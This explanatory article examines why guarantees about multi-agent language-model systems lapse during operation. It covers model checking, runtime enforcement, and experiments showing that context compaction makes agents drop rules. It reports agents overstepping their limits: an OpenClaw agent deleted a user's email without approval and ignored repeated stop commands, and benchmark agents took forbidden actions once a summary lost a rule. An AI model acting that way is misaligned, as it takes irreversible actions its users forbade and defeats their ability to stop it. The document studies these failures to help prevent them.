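# Why guarantees about multi-agent systems lapse during operation, and how they can be kept

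## What a design-time guarantee assumes about a running system

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that each choose their own actions and work on a common task by exchanging messages, dividing up the work or checking one another's results. The builders of such a system usually want to promise something about it before they switch it on, for instance that it will never pay the same invoice twice. To give a design-time guarantee, they establish before deployment that the system will satisfy a property like this as long as certain stated assumptions hold.

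A design-time guarantee can be correct on the first day and no longer hold six months later, even if its proof contains no error. In the meantime, someone may have replaced an agent, an old instruction may have dropped out of the text an agent works from, or the provider may have changed the underlying language model.

### Inside a language-model agent

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model takes in text and writes text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does the rest. On each turn, it sends the model the agent's standing instructions, the history of the work so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function, such as one that reads a file or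 sends an email. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through these tool calls, which makes them a natural place to look for broken rules.

A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and this limit is called its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts it at up to one million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) for recent Claude models. The standing instructions, every message, every tool result and the model's own output all count toward it, so an agent that works for long enough will fill it. Even before then, the model picks out any one thing in the text less reliably as the text gets longer.

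When the context window is full, some of the text has to be removed. The crudest method is to cut the history from the front, where the oldest instructions are. *Turn* (2026), which presents a programming language for agents, lists this among the recurring failures of existing frameworks. Anthropic recommends compaction instead, in which a model replaces the earlier turns with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can request a summary at any time or have one written automatically once the text reaches a set length. OpenAI also offers automatic compaction. Any summary omits some details, and Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose ones whose importance only becomes clear later.

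Groups of agents also change through handoffs, turnover and model updates. In a handoff, one agent passes unfinished work to another, usually with a short written record of where things stand. In agent turnover, agents join, leave or are replaced while the system keeps running. A model update replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's name, instructions and tools. Providers announce some updates, such as the retirement of an old model, but not others. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers change a model's weights, its safety policies or the servers that run it while customers keep sending requests to the same address.

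### Three agents and two rules

Consider a company that uses a team of three agents to answer outside requests for documents. The request handler reads each request and either refuses it or picks out the file that would answer it. The reviewer reads the file and approves or rejects it. The sender emails files and explanations to the people who asked. The company sets two rules:

Rule 1: no file leaves the company unless the reviewer approved that file.

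Rule 2: every refused request eventually gets an explanation.

The two rules can fail in different ways. Rule 1 is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. "Safety" here doesn't imply danger, so even a rule about fonts could be a safety property. Rule 2 is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined both properties, including the definition of liveness that follows.

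A run of a program can be modeled as an infinite sequence of states; if the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program satisfies it if all the program's possible runs are in the set. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in P. Once the sender has emailed an unapproved file, for example, Rule 1 stays broken even if the file is approved the next morning. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in P. A customer whose request the handler refused three weeks ago may still get an explanation tomorrow, so no finite log can prove that the team has broken Rule 2.

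Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A rule that seems to be neither can therefore be split into one of each. For example, "The sender sends every approved file and no others" combines a safety property, that the sender never sends an unapproved file, with a liveness property, that it eventually sends every approved one.

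Most companies would replace "eventually" with "within two working days". With that deadline, Rule 2 becomes a safety property, because a missed deadline happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. Xiao and colleagues get a similar effect by working with sessions that end. An obligation the agent hasn't met is pending while the session is open and failed once the session closes.

### The guarantee is a conditional

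Written out in full, a design-time guarantee has the form: if assumptions A hold, then every run of the modelled system satisfies property P. The "if" does a great deal of work. In the contracts that Xiao and colleagues use, which come from the engineering of physical control systems, an agent fulfils its contract when each of its possible behaviours either satisfies the guarantee G or falls outside the assumption A:

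behaviours of the agent ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

Xiao and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays refunds. Its contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent pays only within the authorised limit. If the policy service starts to supply invalid information, the agent can pay out any sum without breaching the contract, because the guarantee covers only runs in which the assumption holds. Xiao and colleagues call a contract "idle" once its assumption has failed beyond repair, when the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the running system.

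Some researchers find this all-or-nothing behaviour too harsh for systems that constantly drift a little. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes contracts in which a small breach of an assumption weakens the guarantee proportionately. Such contracts would suit long-running agents, but according to the paper, nobody yet has methods to derive these relaxed assumptions for language-model agents or to update them as conditions change.

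A guarantee about a modelled system also assumes that the model matches the world. A proof relates the system to the model, but it doesn't relate the model to the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes this point from Smith (1985) and illustrates it with a payment. The books may show a sum within budget even though the service also charged a fee that nobody recorded. In the document team, the model might contain an event "sender attaches file". If the sender can also paste the file's contents into the body of an email, the contents can get out without that event occurring.

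### What changes while the system runs

Suppose the company's engineers examined the design and concluded that no run of it breaks Rule 1. Their conclusion depends on at least three assumptions, which they may not have written down. The first is that the sender can see the rule whenever it decides whether to send a file. The second is that the handler, reviewer and sender now running are the ones the engineers checked. The third is that each agent still responds to a given input as it did during the checks. Long operation can undermine each assumption in a different way.

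One assumption is that the rule is still in the sender's context. After weeks of work, the sender's context window fills and the harness compacts the history. The summary might list the emails still to be sent but omit a message from the first day about waiting for approval. Nobody has revoked Rule 1, but the model makes the sender's next decision with no trace of it. Experiments have begun to measure how often this happens. A rule that arrived in a message partway through the work is more likely to be lost this way than one in the standing instructions, which the harness resends with every call. Even a rule in the standing instructions competes with a very long text for the model's attention.

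Turnover breaks the assumption about who is on the team. The company brings in a faster reviewer, and the outgoing one leaves a note that lists the open files but does not explain that "approved" had always meant the reviewer had read the whole document, including the annexes. Testing the new reviewer alone would not show whether the engineers' conclusion still holds, because that conclusion was about three agents working together. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, name stale handoffs as one of the main risks when agents work in a fixed sequence, and note that agents whose individual policies are all acceptable can still conflict, deadlock or duplicate work when combined.

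There is direct evidence that the assumption of unchanged behaviour can fail without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports eight runs of one protocol in May 2026 and eight in June, all on the same dated version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The main score, a measure of coupling, averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The experimenters checked that the protocol and the model's address were identical and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. They inferred this from outside OpenAI and present it as a single documented case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several other signs of such changes, including a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In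 long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

The assumption needs careful wording in any case, because language models do not always give the same answer twice even when nothing has changed. The same review cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and found that repeating a question to the same version produced a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The engineers can therefore reasonably assume only that an agent's range of answers, and how often it gives each, stays the same. This is harder to check than whether two answers match, since a single odd reply proves little. *Silent Updates* (2026) observes that a company's records can also go out of date, because the model its compliance documents refer to may no longer be the one the provider serves.

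These three assumptions are probably not the only ones. *Neither Layer Alone* (2026) adds that facts become outdated, side effects of tool calls accumulate, and goals expire. For example, an employee might edit a file after the reviewer approved it, and the sender would then hold a true record of approval for a version that no longer exists.

There is little research on this side of the problem. Mirto and colleagues sorted 262 papers on checking agents by their main concern and counted 105 on how well agents behave in their tasks, but only 14 on whether evidence about a system stays valid over time. These counts measure how much researchers publish, not how good the work is. Only one person screened the papers, but screening errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

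### Checking beforehand and checking during the run

Engineers can look for violations at two times. In static checking, they examine a specification, a program or a model of the system before it runs, using mathematical proof or a computer search of the possible states. A successful static check rules out a violation in every run the model allows, including sequences of events that would never come up in a test. Static checking can also handle both of the company's rules. But its result is the conditional above, so the guarantee depends on every assumption in the "if".

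In runtime enforcement, a separate program checks each tool call an agent proposes during one actual run and blocks, changes or delays any that would break a rule. Runtime monitoring is a milder version that only reports violations. Before the document team's email tool sends a file, an enforcer could look up whether the reviewer had approved that particular file. This check would work the same way if the sender had forgotten Rule 1, joined the team yesterday or been switched to a new model. It still relies on assumptions, such as that every outgoing file passes through the tool it guards and that the record of approvals is accurate.

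Rule 2 is much harder for an enforcer to uphold. When the team leaves a customer without an explanation, the violation is an omission, so there is no action to block. Xiao and colleagues' enforcer stops a run only when a proposed action would make a violation permanent, and a missing explanation does not become permanent while the session is still open.

### How small risks add up

A small chance of violation on each task matters little in a demonstration and a great deal over months. Suppose the document team has a chance of 0.001 of breaking Rule 1 on any one task, and that tasks are independent, so that what happens on one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n tasks without a violation is then 0.999^n, and the chance of at least one violation is

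1 − 0.999^n

If a team of agents has a 0.1% chance of failing on each task, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 100 tasks, passes one half at 693 tasks, and reaches about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000) at 1,000. A company that tried the team on 100 tasks before launch would therefore see no failures about nine times in ten. Keeping the risk over 1,000 tasks below 1% would require a chance per task of about one in 100,000, which no trial of ordinary size could confirm.

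Independence is a convenient assumption, but agents often violate it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents that start afresh with each task with agents that carry over memories, permissions and commitments. A designer can reason about the first kind one task at a time, but in the second kind a single wrong entry in the stored state can affect every later task that draws on it. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes small deviations that grow in later steps and spread from one agent to those that depend on it. Failures can also share a cause outside all of the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines records of failed multi-agent runs. In 45% of the failures in one hand-made collection, the provider's content filter crashed the run, and the harness then put out a final answer that no agent had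 written. The collection contains only failures, so it gives no rate for how often runs fail.

Dependence can raise or lower the 63%. Suppose an early compaction removes Rule 1 in one deployment out of ten, and the team then breaks the rule on 1% of tasks. In the other nine deployments, the team never breaks it. The average is still 0.001 violations per task, but the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 tasks drops to about 10%, and each affected deployment has around ten violations. If instead the rate is 0.001 at launch and a model update halfway through raises it to 0.01, the chance of at least one violation rises to 99.6%.

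For such cases, a hazard that can change over time is more useful than a constant rate. The hazard is the chance of failure at each moment given that none has happened so far, and statisticians use it to study when machines break down or patients die. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that drift from their commitments over many turns. The 63% comes from holding the hazard constant for all 1,000 tasks, but a trial before launch measures it only at the start, with the original reviewer, a short history and the old model.

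## Proving properties before the system runs

Because a static check covers every run of the model, it can find faults that depend on an unlucky order of events. Suppose the document team's sender can email a file in the few seconds before the reviewer finishes reading it. Testers could run the team a thousand times without seeing this happen, but a static check would expose the fault before any file left the company.

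Static checking can also settle questions that no amount of observation can, such as whether a liveness property like Rule 2 holds, or whether some of the agents can always prevent an outcome, whatever the others do. The second question depends on what the agents could have done, and a log records only what they did.

### Searching every state of the document team

In model checking, engineers describe a system as a finite set of states with moves between them, and a program searches those states for a violation. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) uses a kind of model that suits the document team. Each agent has a finite set of local states and a protocol that lists the actions it can take in each state, always including doing nothing. An action shared by several agents happens only if all of them take part.

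For a single request, the team might have these local states:

| Agent | Local states |
|---|---|
| Request handler | waiting, reading, refused, forwarded |
| Reviewer | idle, reading, approved, rejected |
| Sender | idle, holding, sent, explained |

A joint state consists of one local state for each agent, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them. Suppose that, to save time, the handler forwards each file to the reviewer and the sender at once. The engineers write Rule 1 as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for claims about the order of events:

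G (sent → approved)

G means "at every point of every run", so the formula requires that whenever the sender's state is "sent", the reviewer's is "approved".

The checker starts from (waiting, idle, idle). A request arrives and the handler reads it, which leads to (reading, idle, idle). If the handler forwards the file, the team moves to (forwarded, reading, holding). The reviewer can now approve or reject the file, but the sender can also act first. The checker follows every option, finds a state that breaks the formula, and prints the path to it as a counterexample:

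(waiting, idle, idle) → (reading, idle, idle) → (forwarded, reading, holding) → (forwarded, reading, sent)

The engineers can repair the design by making "send" an action that the sender and the reviewer share, and that the reviewer's protocol allows only in the state "approved". When they run the checker again, it reaches eight of the 64 joint states, and the formula is true in all eight. No move from these states leads to a new one, so the search is complete and the model satisfies Rule 1.

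Rule 2 becomes G (refused → F explained), where F means "eventually". To refute it, the checker has to find a loop in which the team could stay forever without explaining a refusal, and it finds one immediately because all three agents are allowed to do nothing. The engineers therefore have to add a fairness assumption, for example that an agent which remains able to act will eventually do so. This is often safe to assume of a conventional program, but it is a substantial claim about the behaviour of a language-model agent, and the guarantee should state it as a condition.

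### When there are too many states

Ten agents with four local states each have 4^10 = 1,048,576 joint states. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say that symbolic checkers, which represent large sets of states compactly instead of listing them, can handle around 10^15 states and beyond. With 25 such agents, the number of joint states passes 10^15.

A real language-model agent has far more than four local states. The text in its context window alone can take more forms than any checker could search, so engineers have to group these forms into a few categories that matter for the rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents. The verified systems in the review handled plans of about 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies showed model checking on realistic tasks that take hundreds of actions.

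What an agent can see and remember matters too, especially for strategic properties. Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, express these in alternating-time temporal logic. The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in coalition Γ have a joint strategy that makes ψ true however everyone else acts. For the document team, the engineers might ask about

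⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩ G (sent → approved)

The repaired design lets the reviewer refuse to take part in sending, whereas in the original the reviewer cannot stop the sender once the sender holds a file. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2017) presents an open-source checker that handles strategic as well as temporal properties.

A program can check such formulas in polynomial time if every agent can see the whole joint state, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model. The problem becomes undecidable if agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen, which means no program can answer it correctly for every model. Most real teams have partial views and some memory. Engineers can make the problem decidable again by modeling the agents as having no memory, but the answer then applies to simpler agents than the real ones. Ferrando and Malvone instead prove what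 they can beforehand and leave the rest to runtime monitors.

### Checking one agent at a time

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids the joint search by checking agents separately. Suppose the reviewer records its approvals in a log. The engineers then check two claims:

1. If every file in the log has the reviewer's approval, the sender never sends an unapproved file.
2. Only the reviewer can write to the log, and it enters a file only after approving it.

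Rule 1 follows from the two checks together. In general, if component M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and component M₂ guarantees A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. Neither check requires the engineers to build all 64 joint states.

This also helps when the company replaces the reviewer, because the engineers only have to recheck the second claim. But the claims must contain everything the other agents and the company rely on. The outgoing reviewer took "approved" to mean that it had read the annexes. If nobody wrote that into the claim, a new reviewer that skips the annexes still satisfies it, and the engineers will have proved a weaker rule than the company intended.

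Promises that depend on each other in a circle need extra care. Suppose the handler promises to record the reason for a refusal once the sender asks for it, and the sender promises to ask once the handler has recorded it. Both can keep their promises forever by doing nothing, and the customer never gets an explanation. Circular reasoning can work for safety properties, because engineers can show that no agent is ever the first to break its promise. A liveness property has no moment of first failure, so this argument does not work for it.

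Dantas and colleagues warn that checking agents individually misses failures that arise between them, such as collusion and cascading errors. An assume-guarantee proof does account for interactions, but only as they affect the property being proved, so a team with a sound proof of Rule 1 could still deadlock.

### Any number of agents from one template

A company may want to change how many agents it runs without repeating the search for every team size. Parameterised verification proves a property for any number of agents that share a template, a single description of their local states, actions and protocol. For one class of systems, Kouvaros and Lomuscio show that checking a small team is enough. That team's size is called the cutoff, and for this class it equals the number of different agents the property mentions.

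Suppose a company has a pool of identical reviewers that all switch to a new review policy in one shared action. The company wants no two reviewers ever to work under different policies. This property involves two reviewers, so the engineers check a pool of two.

The proof compares the small team with a larger one. Ignoring all but two agents in any run of a large team leaves a run that a team of two could have produced, so if the large team can break the rule, two agents can as well. Conversely, any run of two agents can be extended to a run of the large team by having every additional agent copy the first. Some of the copying takes extra steps, so the proof excludes formulas about what happens in the next step. Such formulas could also be used to count the agents, which would make the problem undecidable.

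Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried this on robots that move along tracks, each with a sensor that may be off by one position. They checked that whenever one robot halts, it "knows" that every other robot is in the goal region, meaning that the others are there in every reachable joint state that looks the same to the halted robot. With 90 robots, an ordinary checker had not finished building the model after an hour. The new method checked two robots in under 0.1 seconds, and the theorem extended the result to any number of robots.

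The theorem holds only if all agents come from the same template and every action belongs either to one agent or to all of them. There can be any number of agents, but that number must stay fixed during a run. The theorem therefore covers starting the system with two reviewers or two hundred, and swapping one copy for another between runs, but not adding a reviewer during a run.

In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019) studied the harder case in which agents join and leave while the system runs. They proved that verification is undecidable in general, found one class of systems for which it is decidable, and gave a partial procedure for another. *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* reduces such systems to finite ones, but only under specific conditions.

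Even when no agents join midway, a cutoff may not exist. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) notes that many parameterised systems have none, even for basic properties. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes an earlier procedure that halts without a result when it finds no cutoff. The paper's own method allows unlimited numbers of agents of several types, which is closer to a company with many handlers, reviewers and senders. Engineers can download some of the tools from this line of research on the web page *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, which labels them experimental.

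If an agent that doesn't fit the template joins the team, the rule may still hold, but the proof no longer shows that it does. Suppose the new reviewer can edit files, an action the template doesn't include. No reviewer edits a file in any run of the team of two, so checking that team could not have ruled out harm from such an edit.

Whether a new language-model agent fits the template depends on how the engineers wrote the template. A protocol lists the actions an agent may take, so the engineers don't have to predict which one it will choose. If the template includes every tool call the harness permits, any model running in that harness fits it. If the engineers left out calls because the current model never seems to make them, the proof may no longer hold after the next model update.

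### What engineers check in language-model systems

Many frameworks for building agents represent the work as a graph, with nodes for model calls, tool calls and human approvals, and arrows for the steps that may follow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts these graphs from four popular frameworks and checks them without manual modelling. To test whether a human must approve every use of a sensitive tool, it deletes all the human nodes and searches the graph from the start. If it can still reach the sensitive tool, some path avoids approval. The document team's engineers could run the same test by deleting the reviewer and looking for a path to the email tool.

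For rules about the order of steps, the tool turns each rule into a small automaton that tracks how far a run has got in keeping or breaking it, then searches every combination of a graph node and an automaton state. This catches a violation on any path through the graph, but the rule has to be worded carefully. In Xavier and colleagues' notation, "a review must follow each draft" counts as broken only if a second draft comes before the review, so a run that drafts one email, sends it unreviewed and stops would pass.

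Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes that they had written themselves, with deliberate faults. It found structural defects, such as steps with no way out, in five workflows and a missing human approval step in ten, though some of those ten arguably didn't need one. Because of how they chose the workflows, these figures don't show how common such faults are in practice. A better argument for static checking is that the tool found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed. On artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about a tenth of a second.

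Engineers can also check tool permissions and typed interfaces before launch. A typed interface fixes the form of the data that passes between steps, so a step that sends files might accept only a file number together with an approval record. But the record can have the right form and still refer to the wrong file. *Lean4Agent* (2026) argues that typed and graph-based workflows give only limited guarantees about meaning, and that advanced models seldom make structural mistakes anyway. Tool permissions are cruder but often more useful. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes an agent for customers' product reviews that can publish a review or pass it to a human but has no tool for changing the text, so nobody has to prove that it will choose not to change it.

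Other projects check plans written by a language model. Dantas and colleagues describe one that checks how a model has divided tasks among several robots, looking for collisions and steps in the wrong order. In another, GPT-5 judged whether plans met their formal specifications. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 96.3%, but nobody had verified that the formal versions of the plans meant the same as the originals.

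This translation step is a serious weakness. On a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o produced formal planning problems with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do much better, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Still, a checker can't detect these translation errors, because it checks only the translated version.

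### Behaviour contracts and the limits of tests

For requirements too loose to express as a formula, Song proposes design-time behaviour contracts. These specify who may make a request, which inputs the agent accepts, what evidence it needs, which outcomes are acceptable, how to grade a run, and the limits on cost, time and tools. Under one of Song's rules, missing evidence never counts as a negative finding. If the document team's sender looks for objections to a file and the lookup fails, it must not conclude that there are none. Since outputs that look reasonable individually can combine into a bad result, Song writes separate contracts for the whole system, for each agent and for each delegation between agents.

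Before a release, engineers run the agent repeatedly through scenarios based on the contract. It must pass every trial for safety rules, while Song's template requires a 95% pass rate for quality rules. Song grades each scenario separately because an average can hide worse performance on a single rule. For example, a new version might raise overall accuracy from 86% to 91% while failing 4% more often on a rule about personal data.

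This method is still a form of testing. If an agent passes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Lowering that bound to 0.001 takes about 3,000 such trials, and the result applies only to the model they tested and to situations like the ones they tested. A proof has no sampling error, but the formal model it is based on may not match the real system. Song supports the method with reasoning and two worked examples, but offers no proofs or controlled experiment.

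### The proof and the deployed system

Costantini gives the main objection to relying on static checks in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (2020). Engineers usually have to translate agents into the checker's language at least partly by hand, and nothing guarantees that the translation is faithful. Agents may also learn, and new ones of a different kind may join an open system. In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini adds that the events an agent might meet are often too numerous to check in every combination, and that designers may not know all of them in advance. Both papers concern agents written in formal logic, which are far easier to model than language models. Language-model agents also tend to plan as they go, whereas most of the static methods in Dantas and colleagues' review need a finite workflow fixed beforehand.

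One response is to assume less about the agents. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentVerify, which places the language model inside a finite-state machine that the engineers control. The proof treats the model as an oracle and does not depend on predicting its answers. The document team's engineers could let the sender attempt any tool call at any time, provided the email tool refuses to send a file without the reviewer's approval. Rule 1 then follows from the harness alone, so no change to the sender can void the proof. *Agentproof* similarly follows every branch of a graph, whichever one the model would choose, so it can raise false alarms about paths that no model would take.

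The harness is also ordinary software, so engineers can sometimes prove properties of its code directly, without translating it. Dafny, for instance, is a programming language whose verifier checks code against conditions written alongside it. Dantas and colleagues report that DafnyPro, which uses a language model to help with such proofs, succeeded on 86% of one benchmark. That figure comes from a single study, and the benchmark did not consist of agent harnesses.

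A proof about the harness still has assumptions, but engineers can inspect most of them. Xavier and colleagues have to trust the agent framework, the Python runtime and their own extraction code. For one framework, that code identifies a human approval step by looking for the word "human" in the step's name. Their guarantee also lapses if the workflow graph changes during a run and nobody checks it again, though repeating the proof takes little computation for graphs of this size.

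The bigger drawback is the limit on what such a proof can cover. For example, a reviewer that approves every file without reading it still satisfies Rule 1. Rule 2 is even harder to prove without assumptions about the agents, because they might do nothing. The engineers could program the harness to send a standard letter if none has been sent within two working days of a refusal. They could then prove Rule 2 without assuming anything about the agents, though a customer might not find the letter a useful explanation.

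## Rules kept in an agent's context, and what shortening it does to them

The company can tell the document team's reviewer in plain words to read a file carefully before approving it, but must rely on the reviewer to comply, because no proof about the harness can guarantee that it will. Chen (2026) observes in *Governance Decay* that organisations increasingly govern agents this way, through policies, standing instructions and stored notes in the agent's context.

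### Why leave the rules with the agents

Plain language can express rules that no program could check. Suppose the company tells the reviewer, "Read the whole document, including the annexes, and don't approve anything that would embarrass a customer." No formula defines embarrassment, but a capable model can judge it reasonably well. It can also apply the instructions to cases nobody foresaw. If an annex is just a link to a second document, the reviewer can infer that it should read that document too.

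*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules side constraints, meaning a user's instructions about how to carry out a task that stay in force until the user changes or withdraws them or their scope ends. Some of the paper's examples, such as a ban on opening files in a confidential folder, would be easy to enforce from outside the agent. Others depend on the agent's judgement. To enforce "cite the primary source, not a secondary one", a program would have to identify the primary source for every claim.

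Agents also follow norms that nobody at the company wrote, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. These norms are part of the model's weights, so they take up no room in the context and summarizing the context can't remove them. But they cover only what the developer chose to train. A developer can train a model not to reveal social security numbers, but doesn't know about Rule 1, which is specific to one company.

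This flexibility means the company has to rely on each agent to follow the rules in its context, and on compaction to keep those rules there.

### How compaction works

Most harnesses start compaction when the context window is around 90–95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Some developers compact much earlier to avoid losing accuracy in long contexts. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

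The harness then has a model, usually the agent's own, summarise the history. Anthropic's default prompt, which Wang and colleagues reprint, is for a summary of the current state, the next steps and anything learned, so that the model can continue the task. It does not mention rules. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses a prompt that does include a heading for constraints and preferences.

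Finally, the harness discards the old history and starts a new context containing the system message (the standing instructions sent with every call), the summary and an instruction to continue. In the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, summaries of fewer than 900 tokens replaced histories of about 100,000.

The summary for the document team's sender might end with "Next step: send the files for requests 213 to 219." This could accurately describe the work and still lead the sender to break Rule 1.

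*Slipstream* (Chen et al.) attributes roughly 90% of the compaction failures in its coding and web-browsing tasks to omissions from the summary. In the rest, the summary altered or invented something. For example, one user wanted an agent to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. The summary changed this to removing them everywhere, and the agent broke the program.

The agent can't detect an error in its summary, because it no longer has the original text to compare it with. When the context fills up again, the next summary builds on the last one, so a missing rule stays missing unless someone repeats it. If the agent passes its summary to a successor, the successor can lack the rule too.

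### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email without her approval. The agent had handled a small test inbox well. Tom's Hardware reports that it was already archiving old messages in some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but the agent began deleting messages from that inbox.

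A screenshot of the chat shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop once in each of the next three minutes. Meanwhile, the agent was running commands to delete everything from before a certain date that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on.

Yue said the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This is her own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. Before the incident, she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but in a reply that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she might have missed something. The loss of the original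 instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages arrived while it was deleting.

Wang and colleagues built a similar test to see whether compaction can produce this kind of failure. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told. The harness used OpenClaw's summary prompt and compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. They collected 20 compacted sessions and continued each one five times with different versions of a "keep going" message, none of which approved a deletion.

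No agent deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of the 100 continuations the agent deleted at least one email afterwards. This happened in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had lost the instruction to wait (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). Those 25 came from only five summaries, so the 8% is a rough figure. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but can't show what happened in her inbox.

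### Breaking a rule that the summary left out

For a more controlled test, Chen designed a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each scenario begins with a rule, continues with harmless work that lengthens the context, and ends with a request that would break the rule. For instance, the rule might ban email to outside addresses, and the last request might be to email a contract to an external lawyer. The grading program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action, so nobody has to interpret the agent's wording.

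Chen tested seven models from different developers in 1,323 episodes across several conditions. No model broke a rule that was still in its full context. After a single compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. When Chen never stated the rule, they took the action it would have forbidden in 47%, so compaction removed almost two thirds of the rules' effect. Rates after compaction varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and GLM-5.1 in none.

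For five of the models, Chen also checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 where the summary did not. Outsiders can deliberately cause a summary to lose a rule, so some of these episodes simulated such interference. Summaries that keep a rule might also be better in other ways, which could explain the difference, so Chen edited summaries for GLM-5.1 directly. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when it was removed, and never when it was put back into the same summary. This is good evidence that deleting the rule causes violations, at least for that model.

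Chen then let three models work from one another's summaries, using only the organisational rules described below. Each percentage is the share of 15 episodes in which the agent broke the rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed almost immune when it wrote its own summaries, but broke the rule in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure. That seems a little too strong, because the rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. Even so, a company that changes only its summarising model could make its unchanged agents more likely to break rules.

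The effect of compaction also depends on the kind of rule. Five of the nine tasks use organisational rules that a model could not know in advance, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points. The other four tasks use safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing social security numbers or not switching off audit logs. Compaction raised violations of these norms by only 6 points. Trained norms therefore survive compaction much better, although this evidence comes from four tasks in one study. A company that tests its agents only on obvious dangers could easily miss violations of its own organisational rules.

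Two features of the design push the violation rates up. First, Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%. Second, every scenario ends with a request for the forbidden action, so the 30% violation rate does not estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. However, one compaction is a mild test for an agent that runs for months. After four rounds, violations reached 78%.

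### How often rules survive a summary

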